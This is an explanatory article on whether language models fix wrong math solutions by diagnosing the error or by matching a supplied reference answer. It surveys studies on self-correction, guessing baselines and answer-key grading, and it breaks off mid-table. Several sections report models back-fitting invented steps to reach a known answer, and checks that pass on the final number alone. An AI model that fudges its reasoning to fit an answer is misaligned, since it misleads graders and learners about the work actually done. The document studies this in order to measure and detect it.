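# Do language models correct wrong solutions by reasoning or by matching the reference answer?

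## What is the difference between correcting an error and matching a known answer?

In error correction, a large language model receives a problem with a wrong worked solution and has to find or fix the mistake. The wrong solution, called the candidate solution, may come from a student, another model or an earlier attempt by the same model. Teachers and researchers often supply the correct answer as well. The model can then write a correction that looks right without having found the mistake, and a reader who checks only the last line cannot tell. Most research on the question uses mathematics and physics, where people can check the final answer and, with more effort, identify the first wrong step.

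*DOP* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) expresses error correction in school word problems as a formula. The model receives a question Q and an incorrect solution W, and writes a correction. A program extracts the final number from the correction and compares it with the number in the standard answer A. The correction scores 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't, and the scoring does not use W.

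The model can be given the correct result in two main forms, a reference answer, which is only the final result, or a reference solution, which includes the full working. Chen and colleagues tried both, as well as a brief explanation with an intermediate level of detail. A reference answer can show the model only that the candidate solution's conclusion is wrong. A reference solution gives the model more to compare with the candidate solution, but also more to paraphrase.

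### A leaking tank

A tap runs water into an empty 120-litre tank at 8 litres a minute, while a leak lets out 2 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill? The candidate solution has two steps:

1. The rates add up to 8 + 2 = 10 litres a minute.
2. The tank fills in 120 / 10 = 12 minutes.

The leak removes 2 litres a minute, so the tank gains 8 − 2 = 6 litres a minute and fills in 120 / 6 = 20 minutes. The reference answer is "20 minutes", and the reference solution is the subtraction and division that produce it.

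Detection means saying whether the candidate solution contains an error. Localisation means identifying the first false step, which here is step 1, since the division in step 2 is correct but uses a wrong number. Diagnosis also requires correctly explaining why that step is false. In this case, the leak removes water, so its rate must be subtracted from the inflow rate. Correction means producing a revised solution, however the model arrives at it.

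Detecting, locating, explaining and correcting an error are separate abilities in language models, so a model that corrects a solution has not necessarily managed the rest. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge solutions to grade-school maths problems, identify the first wrong step and explain the error. GPT-4-Turbo, then the strongest model they tested, flagged 91.8% of the wrong solutions, located the first wrong step in 48.8% and also explained it correctly in 46.3%. The first figure overstates the model's ability to detect errors, because it also rejected about 30% of the correct solutions. The model mostly struggled to locate the error; when it found the right step, it could nearly always explain what was wrong.

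A model can also correct more errors than it detects. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected 148 wrong solutions by Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model. When asked whether each solution was correct, the model labelled 15 as wrong. When asked in a separate prompt to check its work and fix any errors, it reached the right answer in 43. Li suggests that some models correct errors "accidentally", by solving the problem again. Because the two prompts differ, the model may have detected some mistakes only while rewriting, but the number of successful corrections does not measure how many errors it could detect.

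A model that can solve a problem may also fail to correct a wrong solution to it. GPT-4 solved 2,458 of the 2,861 problems that Chen and colleagues used, but failed to correct a wrong solution to 306 of those it had solved. One of these problems asks how far Francine drives in four weeks if she drives 140 km to work each day and stays at home three days a week. When GPT-4 solved it alone, it got 2,240 km. The student had assumed a five-day week and then subtracted the days off, ending at 1,120 km. GPT-4 told the student that the subtraction was the mistake, but it kept the five-day week, which was the assumption it was meant to correct, and arrived at 2,800 km.

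Newer and different models show the same unevenness. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models as tutors. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting errors in a mixed set of right and wrong answers but the worst at picking the student's misconception from a list of 55, with at most 25.5% correct. Qwen3.5-9B was middling at detection but the best at identifying misconceptions, with 54.5% correct. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports that, in longer mathematical work by AI agents, models were moderately successful at telling good attempts from bad, less successful at locating the error, and least successful at suggesting a fix.

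Some apparent failures come from the scoring method, though. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) describes a solution for tan 315° which claims that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 quoted that claim and explained that the signs are the other way round, but it gave the step number as 3 where the human label was 2, possibly because the benchmark counts steps from zero. The scoring required an exact match on the step number, so it counted a correct diagnosis as a miss.

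### Four responses that end at 20

Suppose a model now receives the tank problem, the candidate's 12 minutes and the reference answer 20. Here are four things it might write.

- Diagnosis and repair: "Step 1 is wrong. The leak removes water, so its rate must be subtracted: 8 − 2 = 6 litres a minute. Then 120 / 6 = 20 minutes."
- Re-solving: "The tank gains 6 litres a minute. 120 / 6 = 20 minutes."
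- Copying: "The solution is incorrect. The tank takes 20 minutes to fill."
- Back-fitting: "The rates add up to 10, which gives 12 minutes, plus 8 for the inflow. The tank takes 20 minutes to fill."

All four responses score 1 under the final-number rule. The re-solved response is good mathematics and is enough for someone who only wants to know when the tank is full, but it contains no evidence that the model examined the candidate's work. A model can reach a sound diagnosis by solving the problem afresh and comparing its own 6 with the candidate's 10, and a response that shows this comparison does more than re-solve. The copied response has no derivation. The back-fitted response is worse than the copied one because it leaves the false step in place and introduces a second error, since a rate of 8 litres a minute cannot be added to a time of 12 minutes.

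Capable models do produce back-fitting this crude. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write out reasoning that would lead a student to a particular wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The correct package size is 10, but the student had answered 4. The model set up the equation, correctly found 10, and then wrote that since she had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". A model back-fitting a correction would be aiming at a right answer instead of a wrong one, but it would likewise invent a step to reach an answer fixed in advance.

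Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models a reference solution and asked them to rewrite a student's faulty solution with as few changes as possible. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, often left the student's first false step in place and made further false deductions later so that the last line agreed with the reference. In the paper's example, it gave several contradictory values for x. The same model could solve that step correctly when given only the problem, so a correction fitted to the reference answer does not show that the mathematics was too hard for the model.

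### Telling the responses apart

Two small changes to the tank problem distinguish the four routes. The first is to tell the model, falsely, that the correct answer is 15 minutes. The second is to change the numbers to a 180-litre tank with 9 litres a minute coming in and 3 leaking out, which takes 180 / 6 = 30 minutes to fill, and ask what each response implies for the new tank. The table shows the expected results for a pure case of each route.

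| Response | With 20 supplied | With 15 supplied | Carried over to 180, 9 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and repair | 20 | 20 | 30, and predicts the candidate's wrong answer |
| Re-solving | 20 | 20 | 30, with no prediction about the candidate |
| Copying | 20 | 15 | Nothing to carry over |
| Back-fitting | 20 | 15 | 180 / 12 + 9 = 24 |

Supplying a false answer shows whether a response depends on the reference. It doesn't show whether the model diagnosed the error or solved the problem again, since the answer stays at 20 either way. Real behaviour also doesn't always fit the table. A model might work out 20, then abandon it because the reference disagrees. And 15 is a risky false answer to supply because 120 / 8 = 15, so a model that follows it can give a plausible argument, such as "the leak does not matter here, so divide by the inflow". Experiments with real models do find a pull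 towards the supplied value. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), for instance, model judges scored a value higher when a reference matched it, whether the value was right or wrong.

Changing the numbers tests the diagnosis itself. If the candidate's mistake is to add the leak to the inflow, then on the new tank the same candidate should compute 9 + 3 = 12 and answer 180 / 12 = 15 minutes. (This matches the false reference above only by coincidence.) Under the rival diagnosis, "you forgot about the leak", the answer would be 180 / 9 = 20 minutes. A model could easily misdiagnose the candidate's mistake in this way, recalculate correctly, and pass any check of the final answer.

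The idea is much older than language models. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) studied children's mistakes in subtraction and defined a "bug" as a precise faulty variant of the correct procedure. They treat the claim that a child has a certain bug as a prediction of which problems the child will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers, and they accept the claim only if the bug generates the child's answers to a whole test. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) applies the same standard to AI tutors. In its example, a learner answers eight subtraction problems, and the rule "take the smaller digit from the larger in each column" reproduces every answer, including the two correct ones. A tutor fails if it reports "carelessness", which does not explain why the learner succeeds exactly where no borrowing is needed, or a "borrowing problem" without stating the rule. The equivalent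 for the tank would be "has trouble with rates", which is true but does not predict the learner's answers.

Changing the numbers in a problem may not show which belief led to an error. The candidate may have taken the leak for a second tap, or may believe that one always adds rates, and both beliefs give 15 minutes on the new tank. Ikram and colleagues stress that many different lines of thought can lead a student to the same wrong answer. Diagnosis, as defined above, requires only the false step and the reason it is false. A tutor who also wants to know what the student was thinking would need a problem with a different story as well as different numbers.

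### Why people trust the answer key

Using a known answer is still reasonable. Teachers often mark with answer keys because, according to educational research that Srivatsa and colleagues cite, having an expert solution lets them skip solving the problem and concentrate on comparing. Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, asked twelve examiners of a British school examination to think aloud as they marked. In "matching", the examiner compares the answer line with the mark scheme and awards the marks at once if the two agree. In "scrutinising", which begins when a response is wrong or unexpected, the examiner tries to reconstruct the candidate's reasoning and find the problem. The sample was small, but this division of labour is sensible because a quick comparison identifies the scripts that need slow reading.

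British examination boards usually trust a correct answer. Under Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) for a school mathematics paper, a correct answer without working normally earns full marks, although some questions require working. If the working makes it clear that the answer came from an incorrect method, the examiner awards zero. An answer of "20 minutes" alone would therefore usually earn full marks, while "12 minutes, plus 8 for the inflow" would earn none. Under AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2023), examiners should give students the benefit of any doubt.

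These rules work because a pupil in an exam does not have the answer key. A pupil who writes 20 without having seen the key has most likely worked it out, so the answer is good evidence of the reasoning behind it. If the pupil has the key, the same answer earns the same marks but is no longer good evidence of reasoning. The same applies to a model that receives the reference answer along with the request for a correction.

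The same applies, in a slightly different way, to a model that grades solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by strong models to very hard physics questions and established which ones contained a false step. Of the 107 that did, 83 ended at a wrong answer and 24 still reached the right one. A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags any solution whose final answer differs from the reference would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (77.6%) and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 0.888, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It would still miss the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, and it would never identify which step was false.

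Comparing answers gives excellent evidence about whether a solution is sound, and Yeadon and colleagues say that relying on a trustworthy answer is "not necessarily irrational". In their collection, every solution with a mismatched answer contained an error, and a match cut the chance of an error from 45% to 16%. But 0.888 is not a reliable measure of skill at checking reasoning, because a model can earn full credit for detection on the tank problem by comparing 12 with 20, without any understanding of leaks.

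Reference answers can also be incomplete or wrong, which limits how far they can be trusted. In tests of open-ended question answering, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading against references was too strict in 66 of 624 cases, mostly because the references were incomplete, and too lenient in only 5. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions.

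### Who needs the distinction

How a correction was reached matters more for some uses than for others. A tutor needs to diagnose the error, because a pupil who copies down "20 minutes" will add the leak again in the next tank problem. A pupil's success at the end of a lesson is weak evidence that the tutor made the right diagnosis. Lee and colleagues gave their model tutors either the student's real misconception or a deliberately swapped one, and the success rate barely changed. Their students were simulated by another model, so the result may not carry over to children, but it shows that a tutor can score well without using a correct diagnosis.

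Automatic graders can score the answer and the reasoning separately if they are designed to. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, the grading model had the verified answer and a worked solution, while the models taking the exam had neither. The grader marked whether the final answer was correct and, separately, whether the reasoning supported it. Back-fitting an argument to a known answer would pass the first mark and fail the second. Re-solving the problem would pass both, which is appropriate for an exam that asks for solutions, but a test of correction needs scoring rules that also cover the candidate's mistake.

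People who make training data face this problem at scale, because a model trained on corrections worked backward from a known answer learns to write the same kind. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) describes a training method in which a grader flags the sentence where a solution goes wrong, and two other models judge whether a genuine error occurs there. For a quarter of the flags, the researchers secretly move the mark to a control sentence and leave the grader's stated reason unchanged. If the judges accepted the moved flags as readily as the real ones, their approval would be no evidence of an error. Because the judges see the reference solution, this tests whether they attend to the marked step but not whether they could judge it without the reference.

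People who use models to check other models usually need the check to work without an answer key. They want to check problems whose answers nobody has yet, or work where an acceptable result may hide an unacceptable process. A checker that scored well by comparing the solution's 12 with the key's 20 can't do that for a tank whose filling time is unknown. To catch the error there, it has to detect that the solution added the leak's rate instead of subtracting it.

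## How much does it help a model merely to be told that its answer is wrong?

A reference answer can help a model that never sees it. Suppose a program checks the model's attempts at the tank problem against the correct answer, 20 minutes. If the model answers 12, the program tells it that the answer is wrong and prompts it to try again, stopping once it answers 20. The model learns only whether each attempt is right or wrong, so it has no value to copy or aim for.

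Early research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own work, often relied on such a program. In 2023, Kim and colleagues published RCI, in which a model criticises its answer and then improves it, and Shinn and colleagues published Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failures for the next attempt. Both groups reported clear gains on reasoning questions, but they used the correct answers, or "labels", to decide when the model should stop revising, so the gains did not show that a model could tell when it was wrong.

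### The label as a stopping rule

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of self-correction with and without the labels. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, then look for problems in the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The process stopped as soon as the answer was right when labels were used, but otherwise always ran for both rounds. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school maths), CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options per question) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

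| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, with labels | After two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With a label marking each answer right or wrong, the model retries only the wrong ones, so accuracy can't fall. Without the label, it may also change right answers. In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days cost $75. Asked to find problems with this answer, it described a mistake that wasn't there and changed the answer to $37.50. With a label, the program would have kept $75 without asking for a review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options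 on CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

Later results without labels are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged GSM8K results over several models. RCI raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, while Self-Refine, in which the model writes feedback on its answer and then rewrites the answer, raised it by 5.3. Reflexion without outside tools lowered it by 18.8 points. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 5.5 points, so Self-Refine may have helped mainly by making the models reason for longer.

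In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call label-guided designs "unrealistic" because nobody has the true answers in real use. They object in particular that RCI never revises a correct answer and so hides the damage that revision does. In their view, such designs can't answer any of the survey's research questions, which all concern whether self-correction works in practice. Huang and colleagues allow some exceptions. In programming, automatic tests can show whether code works before anyone has a reference solution, and sometimes a person knows the answer and wants the reasoning, as a teacher with an answer key often does.

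### What guessing achieves

Suppose a question has k options and a model picks the right one at the first try with probability p. If the program rejects the first answer, k − 1 options remain, and a blind guess among them succeeds with probability 1/(k − 1). Accuracy after one retry is therefore

p + (1 − p)/(k − 1).

With an initial accuracy of p = 0.6 and k = 4 options, accuracy after one retry is 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.733, a gain of 13 points without any reasoning. A guesser who crosses out each rejected option is equally likely to find the right one on any of the k − 1 retries, so r retries recover r/(k − 1) of the wrong answers, and k − 1 retries recover all of them. In the example, accuracy rises from 60% to 73.3%, then 86.7%, then 100%.

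Huang and colleagues included this guesser in the first version of their paper. On CommonSenseQA, with five options, two retries should recover half of the wrong answers. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its work. It would take GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached. In a sample of 200 questions, GPT-4 got 36 wrong and fixed 7 of them, where a guesser would fix about 18. (The formula printed in the paper divides by a number that is one too large in each round, but the percentages in its table are correct.)

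The formula also shows why gains in percentage points are misleading. On four-option questions, guessing at random among the three remaining options adds an average of 13.3 points for a model that starts at 60%, but only 1.7 for one that starts at 95%. The recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that become right, is a better measure because guessing gives an expected rate of 1/(k − 1) whatever the starting score.

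The tank problem has no options to cross out, but a model that solves it some of the time can succeed just by starting again, without learning anything from the rejections. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, and a program stops the model at the first right answer, the model succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.3 and n = 10, this is 97%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) covers graph colouring, planning and the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers. A reliable program checked each answer and, if it was wrong, reported only that fact, the first error or (except in the Game of 24) every error. Repeatedly asking the original question without mentioning the failed attempts gave gains comparable to those from feedback. In two of the domains, more detailed feedback lowered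 performance. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) likewise reports no significant difference in graph colouring between telling the model only that its answer was wrong, pointing out one error and listing every error.

### Do models beat the guesser?

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, included the guessing comparison in their experiment. Their mathematics test has 709 questions. In each, the model sees a problem and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and chooses which of four lines of reasoning best leads to that answer, so the task is fairly close to diagnosis. After the model's first response, the researchers either told it that its answer was incorrect and asked for a revised one, or told it that its answer was correct and invited it to confirm or reconsider. Neither message revealed the right option. A model that crossed out its first choice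 and guessed among the other three would recover 33.3% of its errors.

| Model | First answer correct (%) | Gain from the signal (points) | Errors recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 3.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 5.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 7.4 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 6.5 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 1.1 | 41.3 |

Being told that an answer was wrong raised scores by 1.1 to 7.4 points compared with an unaided review, but that review often made the answers worse. GPT-4o's gain, the largest in the experiment, was 6.4 points when measured from its first answers, from 80.1% to 86.5%. Guessing again whenever it was told an answer was wrong would have produced about the same score, 86.7%.

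Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude corrected their wrong answers more often than guessing would, and not by much. DeepSeek-R1 got about 37 questions wrong and corrected 41.3% of them, or roughly 15, while guessing would correct 12. Claude corrected about 45, while guessing would correct about 40. Claude also changed 2.7% of its right answers after being told they were right, so its final accuracy was 87.2%, below the 88.6% it would have reached by keeping its right answers and guessing again on the wrong ones.

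Mistral and Llama did about half as well as chance at correcting answers they were told were wrong. A model that repeated its rejected answer half the time and guessed the rest of the time would get about the same result. Tao and colleagues suggest that models often stick with a wrong answer they are confident in when told only that it is wrong. For these two models, being told whether an answer was right helped largely by stopping them from changing right answers.

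All five models are now old, and newer ones can make too few errors on this test to measure recovery well. GPT-5-mini got 96.8% right on the first attempt and 96.4% after an unaided review. That leaves about 23 wrong answers, so even a large difference in recovery rate would involve only a few questions.

### Using the signal to look for the mistake

A model told that its answer is wrong can also search its own work for the error. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight open models and six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote its solution in separate steps. If the answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to name the first false step without solving the problem again. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued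 from what was left. After up to ten rounds, accuracy had risen by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

Samanta and colleagues also compare their method with majority voting, in which a model answers ten times and its most common answer is taken as final. Their method did better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and test. But the comparison favors their method, because it uses feedback on whether each attempt is correct, while majority voting uses none.

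Two of the tests suggest how much the verdicts help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the method beat voting by an average of 29 points across the eight models. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it won by 9. Voting averaged 39% on GPQA and 32% on AIME, so both tests left room for a large gain. Someone guessing at random, and told after each guess whether it was right, would need at most three retries to answer a GPQA question but would almost never answer an AIME question in as many tries. Much of the 29-point lead therefore probably comes from the rule that retries stop once the answer is correct.

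A better comparison in the same paper keeps the signal that the answer is wrong but changes how the model looks for the error. Instead of naming a faulty step, the model gets its solution back as continuous text and has to quote the faulty passage. On AIME, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 32% to 59% with separate steps and to 50% with continuous text; voting gave 43%. The signal can't explain the difference between 59% and 50%, since the model gets it in both versions. But part of the difference may arise because about a fifth of this model's attempts to quote a passage were unusable, and each of those used up a round.

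Samanta and colleagues had three Claude models locate the first error in each solution and used their consensus as the standard. When a model cut its solution at or before that step, its next attempt succeeded 2.7 times as often as when it cut later and kept the error. Easy problems may account for some of this, because they are easier both to check and to solve. But one example shows how an earlier cut can help. Qwen-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines and used a wrong method in step 3. After the first rejection, it identified step 4 as the error, kept the wrong method and got another wrong answer. After the second, it identified step 3, switched to a different formula and got the correct distance, 7.

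Some models can judge for themselves whether an answer is wrong. When Samanta and colleagues removed the labels and let each model judge its own answers, Llama-70B and Qwen-32B gained less than 4 points, compared with about 15 with labels. GPT-OSS-120B gained 22 points, more than the 18.5 it had gained with labels. The labels weren't the only difference, because without them the model also carried its written review into the next attempt. Still, GPT-OSS-120B's gain contrasts sharply with the losses that Huang and colleagues found in 2023, and their title is too sweeping for a model that checks its own work well.

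### Being told where the error is

Telling a model where its error is helps much more than telling it only that its answer is wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding that mistake, was right 52.9% of the time. People without special training marked most of the solutions and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

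In the fixing test, a program cut PaLM 2's solution just before the false step, had the model rewrite that step until it came out differently, and let it finish from there. This recovered 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Cutting at a random place recovered 5% to 22%, but these figures are slightly too low as a baseline because the random choice could also be "no mistake", which left the solution unchanged. Tyen (2024) explains in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that knowing where the false step is differs from knowing whether the answer is wrong, since a solution can contain a false step and still end correctly.

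Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes, not fixing them. But most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and the experiment supports the conclusion only in a narrow sense of "fixing". Samanta and colleagues point out that continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as solving the problem from the start. The task did not require PaLM 2 to explain why the deleted step was false, so it was closer to re-solving the problem from halfway than to diagnosing the mistake.

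Tao and colleagues seem to disagree with Tyen and colleagues about the bottleneck because their evidence concerns a different ability. On the mathematics test, Tao and colleagues' models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones before receiving any signal, yet their accuracy barely moved. This is evidence that the models can detect that an answer is wrong, whereas Tyen and colleagues measured whether models can locate the mistake. Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps only with detection.

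### How much a rejection gives away

A single rejection reveals the answer to a true-or-false question, where k is 2, and three rejections reveal the answer to a four-option question. On the tank problem, rejecting 12 rules out only one of infinitely many numbers, so a model that then answers 20 has not copied the answer or fitted its work to it. Open questions are therefore a much better one-bit test, as long as the comparison group gets the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule but starts afresh each time. If the model does better when it can see its rejected work, it has found something useful in that work.

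Even then, the model could reach the answer 20 by either diagnosing the mistake or solving the problem again, so the researcher would still need a follow-up question such as the one about the 180-litre tank. Giving the model more help creates a different problem. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compares the bare message "The answer is wrong!" with written feedback from a model that has seen the correct answer, and such feedback can reveal the answer as well as point to the mistake.

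## Does seeing the correct solution help a model find the mistake?

A reference solution gives a model much more information than a rejection does. For the tank problem, it includes the line 8 − 2 = 6, and a model can find the false step by comparing this with the candidate's 8 + 2 = 10, without solving anything. In experiments, supplying the solution moderately improves some models' ability to locate the mistake and produces no reliable improvement in others, even when the same solution helps the model reach the right answer. If models made such comparisons well, the improvement should be much larger.

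### Naming the first false step

Srivatsa and colleagues asked six models to give the number of the first false step in wrong solutions where that step was already known. They used 1,002 solutions to school word problems from VtG, which average about six steps, and 2,077 solutions to harder problems from PRM800K, which average about 13. In the first condition, the models saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, they also saw the reference solution. In the third, each model first used the reference to correct the wrong solution, keeping the student's method and changing only what was wrong, and then received this corrected version in place of the reference. The table gives the percentage of first false steps that each model located.

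| Model | VtG, no reference | VtG, reference | VtG, rewritten | PRM800K, no reference | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
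| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

Picking a step at random would succeed 18.3% of the time on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K.

The reference solution raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 4 to 15 percentage points, so the paper's title, *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, is too sweeping. But the gains are modest, given how much a worked solution reveals. Llama 3.1 405B could solve 92.2% of the VtG problems on its own, but when given a correct solution, it located the error in only 62.4% of the candidate solutions. Within each model's results, solving a problem barely predicted locating the error in it, with a correlation of at most 0.14.

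Srivatsa and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had a rewritten reference on VtG and named the wrong step, it was off by one step in 60.9% of cases. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score from 64.6% to about 86%, but it would also raise the score for random guessing from 18% to about 44%. Some of these near misses may be correct diagnoses with the wrong step number, as in the tan 315° example from Zhang and colleagues.

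### Why the two solutions are hard to compare

Srivatsa and colleagues attribute the modest gains mainly to poor alignment between the student's solution and the reference. One VtG problem asks how many kitchens a space station has if its 72 rooms are split among three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens. The reference solution calculates 72 / 3 = 24 rooms per cylinder, then 24 − 12 − 7 = 5 kitchens per cylinder, then 3 × 5 = 15 kitchens. The student instead calls the number of kitchens per cylinder x, writes 3(19 + x) = 72, and correctly finds x = 5, but the sixth and last step gives 5 as the number of kitchens on the whole station.

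The student's first five steps are correct, but they hardly match the reference. A model looking for the first difference would stop at step 1, where the student introduces an x that isn't in the reference. Llama 3 70B's rewritten version keeps the student's first five steps and changes the sixth to 3 × 5 = 15, so the first difference is now at the student's first error.

Two further results fit this explanation. Srivatsa and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which errors the language models would locate. Its most useful input was how closely the reference matched the candidate solution up to the first error, and one of its least useful was whether the language model could solve the problem. The language models also tended to point to a step after the actual error when the student had misunderstood the question. A misread question can lead to several steps of correct arithmetic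 before any number looks out of place.

Poor alignment between the reference and the student's method can't fully explain the missed errors. Rewriting the reference to follow the student's method added 11.8 points for Llama 3 70B on VtG but only 1.0 for GPT-4o, although human checkers judged 93% of a small sample of GPT-4o's rewritten solutions correct. With the rewritten reference, GPT-4o still missed about 35% of the errors.

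Rewriting the candidate solution may have helped because it gave the model room to compare the two solutions in writing, rather than because it improved alignment. The prompts asked only for the step number, so a model given the original reference had no such room. A fairer comparison would let the model reason at length about the original reference before answering.

### A false step left standing

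Qwen2.5-72B-Math is the exception in the table. On VtG, the reference solution lowered its accuracy from 45.0% to 30.4%, and the model's own rewritten version of that solution lowered it further, to 19.1%, about the level of random guessing. The human checkers judged only about 70% of the model's rewritten solutions correct.

One of the faulty ones shows back-fitting step by step. In the problem, James turned 27 three years ago, and in five years Matt will be twice James's age. James is 30 now and will be 35 in five years, when Matt will be 70, so Matt is 65 now. The student correctly finds that James will be 35 and calls Matt's present age x, but then writes 2(x + 5) = 35, which makes James twice Matt's age in five years and gives x = 12.5.

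Qwen2.5-72B-Math, with the reference solution in its prompt, rewrote the false equation as x + 5 = 35/2, which is the same equation in another form. Its next steps were:

- It multiplied both sides by 2 and wrote 2x + 10 = 70, where the right side should have been 35.
- It solved this correctly, getting x = 30 and x + 5 = 35.
- It subtracted 5 from both sides and wrote x = 65.

The two new errors involve 70 and 65, the last two ages in the reference solution. Since the model could solve the problem from the question alone, its argument was worse with the reference than without it.

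Bad rewriting explains the 19.1%, but not the earlier fall to 30.4%, when the model saw the original reference. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that the model's developers tuned it to solve problems, not to criticise solutions. That may partly explain the fall, but on PRM800K the reference raised the same model's accuracy by 6.6 points.

All six models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues report that a tutor built on GPT-5 judged individual steps better than one built on GPT-4. They also found that judging steps remained much harder than solving problems, especially when the solution contained an error.

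### Solving and recovering with the solution in view

A model that can't identify the false step may still make good use of the reference solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested these two abilities separately. They studied a training method in which one copy of a model, the teacher, sees the worked solution and guides another copy that doesn't (the largest gains from this training did not depend on the solution). Before any training, they measured what the teacher could do with the solution, using three small open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and letting them reason at length before answering.

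The first test used competition problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. With only the problem in the prompt, new attempts succeeded at most 2.9% of the time. With the worked solution added, the success rate was 40.5% for the 1.7B model, 64.2% for the 4B and 58.6% for the 8B. The models were instructed to derive the answer by their own reasoning and not to copy or paraphrase, and the graders accepted only valid solutions, which may explain why the rates weren't higher.

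Many of the successes still relied heavily on the supplied solution. Qiu and Agarwal had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, compare wrong answers written without the solution to right answers written with it. In 105 confirmed improvements, a third of the right answers closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half contained enough reasoning to stand on their own.

The second test measured how often models recovered from an error. For each Qwen3 model, Qiu and Agarwal took 50 of its wrong attempts and divided them into chunks of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each marked the earliest chunk with a mathematical error. The researchers cut each attempt just after the later of the two marks, so that the error was near the end of the remaining text, and had the Qwen3 model continue from there four times. The table gives the percentage of continuations that recovered.

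| Model | Problem only | With another problem's solution | With the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5 | 41.5 | 74.5 |
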